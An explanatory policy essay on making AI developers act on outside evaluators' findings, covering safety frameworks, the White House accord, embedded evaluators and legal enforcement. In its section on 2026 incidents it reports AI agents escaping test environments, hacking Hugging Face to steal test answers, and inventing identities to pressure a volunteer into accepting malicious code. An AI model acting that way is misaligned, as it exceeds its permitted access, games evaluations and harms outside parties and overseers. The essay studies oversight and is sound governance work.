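# Binding AI developers to act on independent evaluators' findings

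## Developers, evaluators and what makes a duty binding

Companies that build the most capable AI models increasingly let outside evaluators test those models. The evaluators report their findings, and in most cases the company decides what to do about them. Whether anyone can oblige the company to act depends partly on the law and partly on how carefully the obligation is drafted.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capability is at or near the highest yet reached. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use "general-purpose" to mean that one model can do a wide variety of tasks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier while its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best, so a model can lose that status as it ages. Laws usually define frontier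 models by the computing power used to train them, which is easier to measure. Brundage and colleagues prefer capability because it bears more directly on risk.

A developer is a company that trains such a model, like OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. A bank that builds a customer-service tool on one of their models is not a developer, because it does not control what the underlying model can do. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, a company that greatly extends the abilities of someone else's frontier model through further training is also a developer.

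### Who evaluates, and what they look at

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Staff give the model questions or simulated tasks, record what it does, and publish some of the results in a "system card", a report that accompanies a release. No outsider has better access, but the company also wants to ship the product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to meet a release date.

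Governments also test models. With the developer's agreement, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can switch off the filters that ordinary users face to measure what the underlying model can do. According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found problems before release that developers then fixed. Since developers already act on some findings by choice, a duty matters when they would rather not.

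Private evaluators, many of them nonprofits, include METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. There are a few dozen such organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and they work on whatever terms the developer will grant. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine a model called Astra before its release, but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

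These evaluators may be answering quite different questions. Testing a model shows what it can do, or whether a safeguard holds when someone attacks it. A compliance review checks whether the company follows its own safety framework, the published document setting out which risks it tests for and what it will do about them. If the company has committed to reviewing threats every quarter, the reviewer checks whether those reviews took place. A company can fully pass a compliance review even if its framework is weak. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this from an adequacy review, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to contain the risk.

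Brundage and colleagues define an audit as checking a company's claims and measuring its systems and practices against outside standards, with access to confidential information. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation because harm can come from a model the company never releases.

The kind of evaluation limits what duties a legislator can attach to its result. A test showing that a model knows a great deal of virology does not by itself show that anyone did anything wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a sequence in which a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards, and the developer then evaluates whether they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That last step is a judgement, and a binding duty transfers some of it from the developer to someone else.

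Evaluation results are also often inconclusive, and the only finding available is that a danger could not be ruled out. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A rule that applies only when an evaluator has proved the danger would not have applied to those models.

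### A finding, a recommendation and an order

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. The model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the developer has added a filter meant to block requests for such help. An outside evaluator gets past the filter in 30 of 100 attempts.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model's filter fails in 30 of 100 attempts. This finding is a claim of fact, which may be right or wrong. If the evaluator then advises the company to rebuild the filter and hold the release until the filter passes a second test, that is a recommendation. Another evaluator could accept every number in the report and reasonably advise something milder. If a regulator with legal power forbids the company to release the model until the filter passes, that is an order. The recommendation and the order call for the same corrective action, but a company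 that ignores the recommendation breaks no rule unless a contract or statute says otherwise, however expert the evaluator and however bad the result.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a lapse in this kind of safeguard at a leading developer.

### Five strengths of obligation

The weakest rule would require only that the company publish the finding. In the invented case, the developer posts the report without the method for beating the filter and releases its model on schedule. Whether anything more happens depends on customers, insurers and journalists. Homewood and colleagues describe a range of disclosure, from no disclosure, to a statement that a review took place, to a detailed report with planned follow-up. They warn that a company that discloses only that a review took place may have little incentive to fix anything.

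A duty to respond adds a deadline, such as 30 days, for the company to act on the finding or explain in writing why it will not. The company may write that few users would try so hard, that it also monitors accounts, and that it considers the remaining risk acceptable. This explanation satisfies the duty, even though the filter still fails 30 times in 100. But the company cannot stay silent, and a court may read its signed explanation after an accident.

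Under a duty to remedy, the company has to fix the filter, and an explanation is not enough. The dispute then becomes what counts as fixed, such as whether ten failures in 100 is good enough or only one. Unless the duty also covers the time before the fix is finished, the company can sell the model while it works on the repair.

An automatic stop settles such disputes before the test. If a rule written in advance halts the release when more than five attempts in 100 succeed, a result of 30 halts it without any further decision. When a developer makes this promise about itself, it is usually called an if-then commitment. For failures of compliance, Homewood and colleagues describe milder and stricter versions, in which the company delays nothing, delays certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delays them until it complies in all areas. The drawback is rigidity. A filter still passes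 if it fails four times in 100, however severe those failures are, and the company has a strong incentive to dispute how the evaluator counts.

Finally, a regulator can review the finding, hear from the company and order it to take a specific action. The regulator can fit the order to facts that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. Disobeying the order is then a breach in itself, even if the company disputes the evaluator's methods. This requires a regulator that has the legal power to issue such orders and is willing to delay a valuable product based on a technical report.

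This ranking measures how much the company must do, not whether anyone can make the company do it. A developer's own promise to stop at five failures in 100 ranks high, even if the developer is free to delete it the day before the test. A statute that requires only publication ranks at the bottom, though it may be very hard to escape.

### The parts of an enforceable duty

A duty of any strength needs seven parts to be enforceable. The table gives an example of each part for a duty to remedy in the invented case, with invented numbers, and a likely result of leaving that part out.

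| Part | In the invented case | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Covered party | Any company that trains a model with more than a stated amount of computing power, together with its affiliates | The company replies that a subsidiary trained the model |
| Trigger | A recognised evaluator reports more than 5 successful attacks in 100 | The two sides argue over whether the result was bad enough to count |
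| Required act | Repair the filter and pass a second test | The company circulates a memo and calls it an appropriate measure |
| Deadline | 30 days from the report | The repair waits for the next version, and the company is never late |
| Someone who checks | The regulator sends a different evaluator to run the second test | The company announces that the filter works, and nobody can contradict it |
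| Sanction | A daily fine, and no release until the filter passes | Breach costs the company nothing |
| Appeal | A tribunal that must rule within ten days | The company sues, says it never had a hearing, and asks a judge to freeze the duty |

The appeal is a concession to the company, but it also protects the duty. Evaluators make mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues want audits to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. A regulator that can show the company had this chance is in a much better position when the company goes to court.

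A part of a duty can also exist on paper but have no effect. The trigger in the table requires an evaluator's report, so a company that decides whether to invite an evaluator, and for how many days, controls the trigger. Four days with a model may be too few to find the hole in the filter. A checker who sees only the documents that the company selects can also be ineffective, as can a fine smaller than a week's revenue from the model.

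### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers and one government institute disclosed that models had reached outsiders' computer systems without permission during testing.

OpenAI was the first to disclose an incident, on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). It had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual refusals reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one piece of software that connected them to the outside, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reported. OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise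 that its own models were responsible.

Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins at three outside organisations. No model had to escape the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built it, had left it with internet access, although the model had been told it had none. Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August, and Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*, traced it to a misconfiguration by the same contractor.

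On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed odd traffic leaving a test. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI does not class the episode as an escape because it had given the agents internet access on purpose.

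Some of this counts against evaluators, since a private contractor's environment and a government institute's test design each contributed to the incidents. Anyone who wants to give evaluators' findings legal force has to address that. The case for outside scrutiny is still stronger, and I think most readers of Anthropic's own later account would agree.

That account shows how wrong a company's first reading of its own incident can be. In July Anthropic called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. While gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to two faults in the models, which read evidence in ways that justified carrying on and kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar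 pointed out that the earliest incident known at the time had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic did not start looking until two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

The incidents are also relevant to deciding what should trigger a duty. All of them happened during testing, and one of OpenAI's models was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. A duty that begins when a developer announces a release would not have covered that model.

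OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and Anthropic paused part of its training for several, Nolan (2026) reported. Some of Anthropic's riskier training environments were still off at the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each company chose what to pause and when to resume. Meanwhile, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing*.

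OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spend six days on its premises, unpaid, working out what the agents had done. METR and Redwood Research say their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. In an accord at the White House on 29 September, six companies promised to use an external auditor or evaluator. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

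## What developers have promised to do with evaluators' findings

Where no law requires a developer to act on a bad finding, the developer may still have promised to. Since 2023, the large developers have made many promises to governments, the public and, more recently, evaluators. Most of these promises are weaker in their exact wording than they sound in summary.

### How to read a promise

An invented but typical commitment reads, "If we judge our safeguards inadequate, we may delay release." The company does the judging, so if an evaluator gets past a safety filter in 30 of 100 attempts, the commitment has no effect unless the company agrees that 30 is too many. Even then, "may" only permits a delay that the company was already free to choose.

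Changing "may" to "will" helps a little, because the company then has to delay, but only if it first reaches a conclusion it would rather not reach. Rewriting the condition as "if an outside evaluator gets past the filter more than five times in 100" helps much more, because outsiders can then tell whether the company kept its word. It also matters who must approve a change to the text and how much notice the company must give.

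The strength of a developer's promise depends partly on its verb. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers edit their safety frameworks, ranks "must", "will", "commit to" and plain present-tense statements of practice as the strongest wording. Next come "intend" and "aim", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend". Promises also differ in what the company agrees to stop. For example, a promise not to release a model externally leaves the company free to use it internally.

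### The halting clauses

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the earliest frameworks. The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

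Twelve companies have since published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. One criterion was whether the company has a clear policy to pause development when it cannot achieve the safeguards it requires. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest on this criterion, at 50%, and the other eight, including Google DeepMind, scored 25% or less.

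The wording explains the scores. The table shows clauses that either Zhu or Stelling and colleagues quote. Since the versions shown, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made smaller revisions, and xAI has made a larger one.

| Developer and version | What it promises | What it leaves to its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.0 (2026) | It "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" while it is ahead of its competitors | Whether it is ahead, and whether the argument that it has contained the risk is strong enough |
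| OpenAI, 2 (2025) | It will "halt further development" at the capability level it calls Critical | Whether a model has reached that level, and whether to adjust safeguards after a rival releases a similar system without them |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (2025) | Its safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Whether an update is necessary, and how much weight to give to the risk that competitors already pose |
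| Meta, 2 (2026) | It "will not deploy the model externally" if testing suggests high risk, unless it has strong evidence that safeguards work | Whether the evidence is strong enough, and what to do with the model internally |
| xAI (2025) | It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Whether a risk is "material and unjustifiable", and whether to act even then |

None of these clauses is triggered by an outside evaluator's finding. An evaluator would also struggle to show that a company had broken its own rules, since no company has set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. xAI's framework did set a measurable limit on dishonesty, requiring that a model give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. That standard was lax, but anyone could check it. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with its own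 judgement of whether each risk is acceptable.

Companies' frameworks usually make clear who would decide whether to stop, but rarely what would oblige them to stop. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to proceed or stop, and OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by its executives.

Companies' written commitments give outsiders a smaller role than their public support for evaluation suggests. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic had promised roughly annual outside reviews, but only of whether it followed its own procedures. OpenAI once committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". According to Zhu, it later replaced this with a clause that left outside evaluation to its own discretion, and did not list the change among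 the twelve items in its change log.

Stelling and colleagues scored only companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Their benchmark also comes from a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped propose, so a company could reasonably dispute some of the criteria. That matters less for the halting clauses, which readers can judge from the quoted text.

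### What Anthropic did to its pledge to pause

Anthropic's pledge to pause was the best known of its kind, and it has changed twice. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said the policy implied a commitment to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures.

Version 2.0, of October 2024, softened this. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and another senior officer could approve faster or simpler interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

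Anthropic kept a firm commitment on training up to version 2.2. If a model in training became as capable as one that required a stated level of security, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented" that level and established that it was sufficient. This was close to an automatic stop. Anthropic still measured the capability, but the result determined what it had to do next, whatever competitors were doing.

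Version 3.0 removed that clause in 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also dropped a commitment to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as a security measure.

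Anthropic still has a pledge to pause, but it now depends on how close competitors are rather than on Anthropic's own security. Because OpenAI and Google release models of similar strength, Anthropic could rarely have clear evidence that no competitor was close. Without it, the pledge would not apply even if an evaluator proved that a safeguard had failed completely.

Anthropic openly announced the end of its unilateral pause and explained it at length, but other changes in the same revision are harder to find. Zhu counted 86 material changes. Anthropic did not mention 27 of them in its account of the revision, and it described another 31 only as part of a general class, without giving the direction of the change. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for five other revisions, but not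 for this one, which is the largest.

In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic undertakes to publish a risk report every three to six months, and outsiders can see whether it does. But it promised only to work towards making outside review of those reports a practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change the text at any time, which is slightly too harsh given the undertaking to publish reports.

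### How often companies rewrite their promises

Anthropic is not unusual in this. Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Zhu asked whether the revision changed what each commitment required and, if so, whether someone reading only the company's account of the revision would find out.

Eight of the revisions came with such an account. Those eight made 392 material changes, and a reader could not properly identify 64% of them from the accounts. The accounts did not mention 30% of the changes at all. For the rest of the 64%, they named the general subject but not what the company had done. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

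One of Zhu's categories covers the promises that matter most here, those about what a company must do after a given test result. Companies made 60 material changes in this category. Of the 57 that came with an account, 53% were unidentifiable on the strict count and 28% on the looser one. Both figures are slightly better than average, but the sample is too small to show that companies are more candid about consequences than about anything else.

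Meta openly disclosed a large change in its 2026 revision. In its earlier framework, it had said of a high-risk model that "we will not release the frontier AI externally". In one line of the new change log, Meta states that the measure for such models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It also added 57 new commitments. In March 2025, by contrast, Meta had replaced the file of its earlier framework without changing the version number, 1.1. The replacement changed what would trigger non-release and narrowed the scope from models that match or exceed the frontier to models that exceed it.

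Companies were vaguer about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were unidentifiable, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the looser count, the gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Companies seem to hint at weakenings rather than omit them entirely. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

Zhu used Claude models for much of the classification and for all the reliability checks, and no second person classified the changes independently. The models agreed well on which changes were material but less well on whether a company had announced them. The finding that most changes weaken a promise is therefore more reliable than the exact share of changes that went unannounced. That finding also holds when any one company is excluded.

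Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a promise. Evaluators would then know if the text they were checking a company against had recently been weakened, though the company could still weaken it. Laws in California and the European Union already require companies to explain revisions, but a company can do so without listing what it changed.

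### Promises to the White House

Companies have also made promises to governments, which might seem firmer because a company cannot rewrite them alone. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments include having internal and external testers attack models before release, protecting model weights, and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety tests.

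Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI and averaged 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that secured its model weights well but did not disclose this got no credit for it. They see this as a fault in the commitments, since nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance. The indicators cover whether a company tests its models, lets outsiders test them and reports the results, but not whether it fixes what the testers find, because the companies had not clearly promised to.

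The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does address this. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a single page with four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment.
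2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company remedies any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators, and is to "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

Read on its own, the last layer is a duty to remedy. It also gives the task to people who can do it, since a board, unlike an evaluator, can overrule a chief executive. But the accord lacks much of what an enforceable duty needs. It doesn't define what counts as an issue or when one has been remedied, sets no deadline for repairs, and gives nobody outside the company the power to insist on them. As NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out, it also has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards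 they apply.

The accord also carries no legal weight and suggests that companies "should" adopt the controls, Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories also said that they "are committed to doing this" and that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet policy, told Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

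In early December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. These deadlines apply to setting up the system, but none applies to fixing a model. The announcement also suggests that each company will choose its own auditor.

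The government has created an interagency "Super Intelligence Force", which coordinates federal policy and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Those duties would not let it order a signatory to fix anything.

### Evaluators inside the company

The most recent promises concern access. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators ongoing access like its own employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so even if no other company did. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models and their training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks,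 although those supervisors belong to an agency that can give the bank orders.

Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff receive access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay before publication.

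Both companies have therefore given up some control over what the public hears. This is useful because an evaluator who can publish without a veto can embarrass the company, warn its customers and give regulators evidence. But neither company appears to have promised to act on evaluators' findings, or even to respond in writing by a deadline. The agreements provide only for publication, the weakest of the five strengths of obligation, and they allow redactions.

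The access itself also depends on the company's consent. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges wrote a month before the terms came out, but the terms do not seem to change the point. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," though Krell still preferred six to none.

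### How Anthropic answered METR

METR published an unwelcome finding in its reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic had no duty to respond. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low as of July.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

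This review predated the access that Anthropic announced in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions. The case is encouraging evidence that an evaluator can publish bad news.

The case is less encouraging on the question of whether the company must act on criticism. Anthropic appears not to have answered the October review publicly. It may have changed its monitoring privately, but nobody outside the company can tell. Even a modest duty to respond would have required Anthropic to say which criticisms it accepted, what it would change and by when.

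Anthropic did answer a different METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published it on 5 November, after about 11 weeks of working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI itself. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had no say over METR's highest-level conclusions on risk, and METR could state when those conclusions depended on something it had to leave out.

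Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the pace of progress, where Anthropic stood in relation to its own policy, and new safety and security measures.

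That defence is plausible. But if greater access leads to heavier redaction, a right to publish is less useful than it seems, unless a regulator can read the full version. In October the company held a veto and used none of its powers, but the reviewers had seen little beyond one document. In November the evaluators saw far more, but redactions removed most of the best evidence from the public version.

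The November work also raised the question of who decides whether a trigger has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy appeared to have been crossed already.

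Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether evaluators are right. It can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates since the previous report to its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Evaluators have little to hold a company to if it can change the threshold their findings depend on, though a change may well be an improvement, as when the company learns that its old measure was poor.

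Outside review can still change what a company writes. After reviewing Anthropic's February report on automated research, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text along lines that METR had already taken into account in an updated review. The evaluator and the company appear to have been correcting the document together without compulsion. However, revising a risk report is much easier than holding back a model for a month, so this cooperation is weak evidence of how a company would respond if a finding called for a delay.

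### The case for flexible promises

Competition is the most serious of several reasons companies have to avoid firm promises. If one developer pauses and its rivals don't, a less careful company may release the dangerous model anyway. Anthropic partly used this reasoning to explain version 3.0 of its policy. It wanted unilateral commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and would separately set out the risks that the whole industry has to address. An earlier version already let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

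I think this is a good argument against relying on any one company to stop alone, but a poor one against an obligation that covers all of them, since a company loses much less by stopping if its rivals must stop too. Clauses that measure risk against competitors are also dangerous because, if several companies adopt them, each can cite the others' lower standards as a reason to lower its own.

Uncertainty is a better reason to keep the details flexible. Nobody knew in 2023 which tests would be informative in 2026, and a company that had fixed its thresholds then might now be pausing over harmless results and ignoring dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, pursue goals other than minimising legal risk, and work under several legal systems at once. These points support letting companies revise their tests, but companies could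 do so while listing the changes and without being the only judges of whether they have met their own tests.

Replying to a critic, Amodei also pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had made, which included delaying the Mythos model, filtering aggressively for biological risks, supporting California's AI safety law and refusing to sell to companies based in China, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. These sacrifices are evidence against the view that a company will never act on a danger unless someone forces it. But Anthropic made them voluntarily, so an evaluator with a bad finding next year could not use them to compel Anthropic to act, let alone OpenAI or xAI.

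Companies could make firmer commitments by adopting clauses their peers have already written. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

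## Enforcing a company's promise without a new safety law

A company's promise is enforceable only if someone can take the company to court for breaking it, however firmly the promise is worded. Where no AI safety statute applies, that could be the other party to a contract, an official who polices misleading business statements, or the company's own shareholders. OpenAI is a special case because in 2025 it made commitments to two state attorneys general about who can halt a release.

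### Putting the promise in a contract

A published safety framework is usually not a contract, since nobody gives the company anything in return for it. But an evaluation agreement is a contract, because the evaluator provides its work in exchange for access. The two parties could add a clause requiring the company to delay a release until it has fixed any failure the evaluator reports.

If the company released the model anyway, the evaluator could sue. Proving the breach would be simple if the clause specified a measurable result, such as more than five successful attacks in 100 attempts. Getting a useful remedy would be harder, because courts normally award money for the claimant's own loss, and an evaluator loses almost nothing when a company releases a dangerous model. The evaluator would have to ask the judge to order the company to keep its promise, which judges do mainly when money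 would be an inadequate remedy. The company could agree in the contract that money would be inadequate, which would make an order more likely but not certain.

The people the model might harm usually can't sue to enforce this contract. American courts let outsiders enforce an agreement only if the parties intended to benefit them, and company lawyers routinely add a clause saying the parties had no such intent.

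The evaluator may not want to sue either, because it depends on the company for its next invitation, and the two can rewrite the clause whenever both agree. There is currently little to sue over, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with evaluators appear to contain no such clause.

A large customer would be in a stronger position. A government department could make its purchases conditional on the developer fixing the problems evaluators find, and stop buying if the developer refused. An insurer could set the same condition for its cover. But the developer could still release the model to everyone else, so the pressure depends on how much the contract or policy is worth to the developer.

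### Treating a broken promise as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Private people cannot sue under the FTC's statute, but states have similar laws, and some of these can be enforced privately. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general can sue without showing that any customer lost anything, while a private person must have lost money or property.

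A company risks liability under these laws if it promises to hold a release after a bad finding and then releases anyway. The risk is much lower for a company that said only that it "may" delay, because its statement was never false. Either company could argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of the developer's testing policy, or that a safety policy is a contribution to public debate and not advertising. Nike made the second argument about its statements on working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and California's supreme court rejected it in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002).

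Deception law requires companies to be truthful but not careful, so a company can comply by withdrawing its promise. Anthropic openly announced the end of its unilateral pause, which gave regulators little to object to from that day on. The unannounced changes that Zhu counted are easier to challenge, because customers may still believe the older version.

An FTC case can also lead to years of outside scrutiny. In 2012 the agency settled a complaint that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly shared it. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme for 20 years, adjust it based on test results, and have an independent assessor report on it every two years. Such an order works much like a statute for the company it binds, because the FTC can seek fines for a breach, which it usually cannot do for a first deception.

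The assessments were disappointing. PwC, the assessor, reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during those years that an app developer had passed users' data to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2019, seven years after the original order, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaching it. The agency also required future assessors to do their own testing rather than rely mainly on what managers told them.

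The FTC is not close to a similar order against an AI developer. It opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies (ABC News, 2026, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*). In October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The marketing materials would let investigators compare what each company told customers with what it did. Such investigations can take years (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

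### California's case against OpenAI

California has moved faster. In September, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and he then issued a subpoena for a broader inquiry, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

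The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major lab had identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards.

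No court has ruled on the claims. If California wins, developers will have good reason to think that a public assurance about safety can cost them money. But the case would not settle what happens when a company ignores an outside evaluator, because it concerns OpenAI's conduct and what OpenAI said about it.

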